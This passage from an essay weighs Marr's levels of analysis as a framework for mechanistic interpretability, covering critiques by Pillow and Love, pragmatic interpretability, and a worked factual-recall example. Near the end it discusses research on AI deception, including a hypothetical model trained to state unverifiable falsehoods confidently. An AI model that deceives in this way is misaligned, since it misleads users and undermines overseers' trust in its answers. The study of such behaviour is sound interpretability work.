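Other critics think Marr gave the computational level too much importance. At a debate in Cambridge about Marr's legacy, Jonathan Pillow argued against the three levels and Máté Lengyel defended them. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* (2024), Pillow says he revered the levels and taught them for years, but came to think Marr was wrong to start with the computation.

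Pillow grants that this order works for easy problems, such as finding the direction of a sound. In 1948, long before anyone had evidence for it, Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit in which nerve fibres delay the signals from the two ears by different amounts, and each cell responds most when both signals reach it together. If a sound reaches the left ear 0.3 milliseconds before the right, the most active cell is the one whose left fibre adds 0.3 milliseconds more delay than its right fibre. The most active cell therefore indicates the sound's direction.

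Pillow thinks hard problems such as recognising objects are difficult even to define usefully. He describes Marr's zero-crossings and 2½-D sketch as dead ends for computer vision, overtaken by systems trained on large datasets. He also points to discoveries such as grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are, and which nobody had predicted from the computational problems the brain has to solve.

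Pillow also objects that the levels are harder to separate in a brain than in a digital computer, because the connections between cells may be the computation. Pillow adds that the levels don't classify research neatly, since a recurrent neural network could fit at any of the three, much as researchers disagree about where to put circuits.

Pillow himself ends his article by urging neuroscientists to keep seeking a computational understanding of the nervous system, so he objects to Marr's order of work, not his goal. He prefers to divide models into descriptive ones, which capture patterns in data, and normative ones, which specify what would be best for some objective. Researchers use normative models to answer much the same "why" question that Marr asked. The failure of Marr's programme for recognising objects is good evidence that researchers shouldn't wait for a theory before they look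 at data. But it doesn't show that describing a system is enough to understand it, and Pillow doesn't claim that it is.

Love would start at the algorithmic level, the middle of Marr's three. He argues that theories at the computational level have too few constraints. When a theory of ideal behaviour doesn't match what people do, its defenders can change their assumptions about the goal or the environment until it does. A theory at the algorithmic level is more specific, so researchers can test it against behaviour and the brain, and then compare it with theories of ideal behaviour.

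His best example concerns how people learn categories. They might compare new things to individual examples they remember, or to an average they have formed. Models of both kinds fit people's choices so well that the debate lasted for decades. Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Love then compared the models' changing internal states with brain activity, and the models that store individual examples matched it better.

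Love also imagines a perfect scanner that records every neuron at every moment. He doubts that its recordings alone would suggest how to teach a class or treat depression. Interpretability researchers can already record every activation in their networks, so they can test his view, and so far it looks right.

For a trained network, Love's approach seems better than insisting on starting at the top or bottom level. It also fits how Lindsey and colleagues found unexpected sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by starting from a feature they already understood. But Love's advice is about how to find a computational theory, so it doesn't challenge the conclusion that most of the theory is still missing.

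### Judging methods by their use

One can also accept that computational-level understanding is still missing and think that it doesn't matter much. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a pragmatic form of interpretability, which judges methods by how much they help with practical tasks. On this view, a method that reliably catches a model giving harmful answers succeeds even if no one can explain why the model's computation suits its task.

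He and his colleagues partly agree. They write that, in an applied field, the best measure of understanding may be whether people can fix existing systems or train better ones. This measure has an advantage over the feeling of understanding, which can be just as strong when the explanation is wrong.

But practical success may depend on a better theory. He and colleagues give reasons why finding the part of a network that causes a behaviour may not be enough to fix the behaviour. When researchers change that part, other parts may compensate. A different model, or the same model on other inputs, may also produce the behaviour in another way. They add that researchers often don't know why a mechanism develops during training, which makes it hard to design a system that will or won't have it.

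A method that passes a practical test may also fail on cases the test didn't include, so someone has to judge how similar new cases are to the tested ones. The pragmatic view is a sound way to choose between methods for a well-defined job, but it doesn't remove the need to know when a test result will hold for new cases.

### Using the levels as a guide

Vilas and colleagues think interpretability researchers should use Marr's levels to plan their work. They warn that working upwards from small parts still depends on theory, because researchers choose which parts to study, how to change them and which behaviours to record. Neuroscientists once hoped that complete maps of the brain's connections would lead to explanations of its abilities, and were disappointed. Vilas and colleagues want researchers to state their assumptions at every level so that they can test them.

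They show how this would work for factual recall, using four levels like those in Marr and Poggio's original version:

1. **Computation.** A fact has a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, capital and Paris. Given the first two, the model has to supply the third.
2. **Algorithm.** The model raises the scores of words associated with the subject, with the relation, and with both together. It then adds the scores and chooses the highest.
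3. **Basic operations.** The model looks things up in a memory made of pairs. One half of each pair detects a pattern, such as a mention of France, and the other half supplies associated information.
4. **Implementation.** Certain layers of the network act as this memory.

With made-up scores, the algorithm might complete "The capital of France is" like this:

| Candidate | From "France" | From "capital" | From both together | Total |
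|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Lyon | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers can use each level to work out what to look for at the others. If the proposed algorithm is right, for example, some units should respond to "France" and raise the scores of both Paris and Lyon. Vilas and colleagues insist on severe tests, which an explanation would probably fail if it were wrong. They suggest comparing the results with those from untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues used this comparison to expose the problem with translating activations too freely.

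The example is least developed at the computational level. Vilas and colleagues say that an explanation at this level should include why the behaviour occurs, but they say only that a setting where people expect truthful information, such as a chatbot, encourages factual recall. This does little more than state the goal. A fuller explanation would add that facts about France appear in many documents and rarely change, so a model that has stored them will predict new documents better.

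He and his colleagues use deception as their example. At the computational level, they would ask what counts as lying for an AI system, what purpose a lie serves in the model's overall behaviour, and which inputs and internal states lead to one. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and combines it with whatever makes it deceive. Only then would they look for the units involved. Defining deception first helps because researchers might otherwise find a circuit for something else, such as role-play or an honest mistake.

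Their plan for the computational level is mostly a list of questions and experiments, not a theory. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by researchers in the field, concedes that their methods need conceptual as well as practical improvements. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework. Marr's levels might provide one, but their usefulness for planning research is still mostly undemonstrated.

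### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

The main practical benefit of a computational theory would be letting researchers predict what a model will do with inputs unlike any that people have tested. Marr complained that nobody could determine how some programs would respond to a particular case "other than by running the program". Tracing a circuit on each new prompt has the same limitation, because it can explain what the model did only after someone has thought of the prompt and run the model on it.

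A theory can identify troublesome cases in advance, as Marr's theory of stereo vision does with a tangle of wire. A theory of factual recall could do the same. Suppose one theory is that a model supplies true facts, and another is that it supplies whatever text is likely in that kind of document. Both predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is". But in a story about a teacher who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the first theory predicts "Canberra" after "He told the class that the capital of Australia was", and the second predicts "Sydney". Researchers who studied only ordinary factual prompts could describe the circuit in great detail without noticing that the two theories differ.

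A theory may also be wrong about what the network has learned, as a theory based on the reward was about the CoinRun agent. Researchers can test a theory by studying the network's parts. In the story about the teacher, for example, they could use patching to test whether the model's answer depends on its representation of what the teacher believes. If it does, the model should also go along with other mistaken characters, including ones nobody has tested.

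The stakes are higher for deception. He et al. hope for theories that predict whether a model will deceive, given its input and internal state. Suppose raters reward a model's confident answers during training, even when they can't check them. One would then expect the model to state falsehoods confidently on questions the raters couldn't check, whatever the topic. Researchers who had only found a circuit active in known cases of deception would have no particular reason to test the model on those questions, and wouldn't know whether the circuit would be active there.
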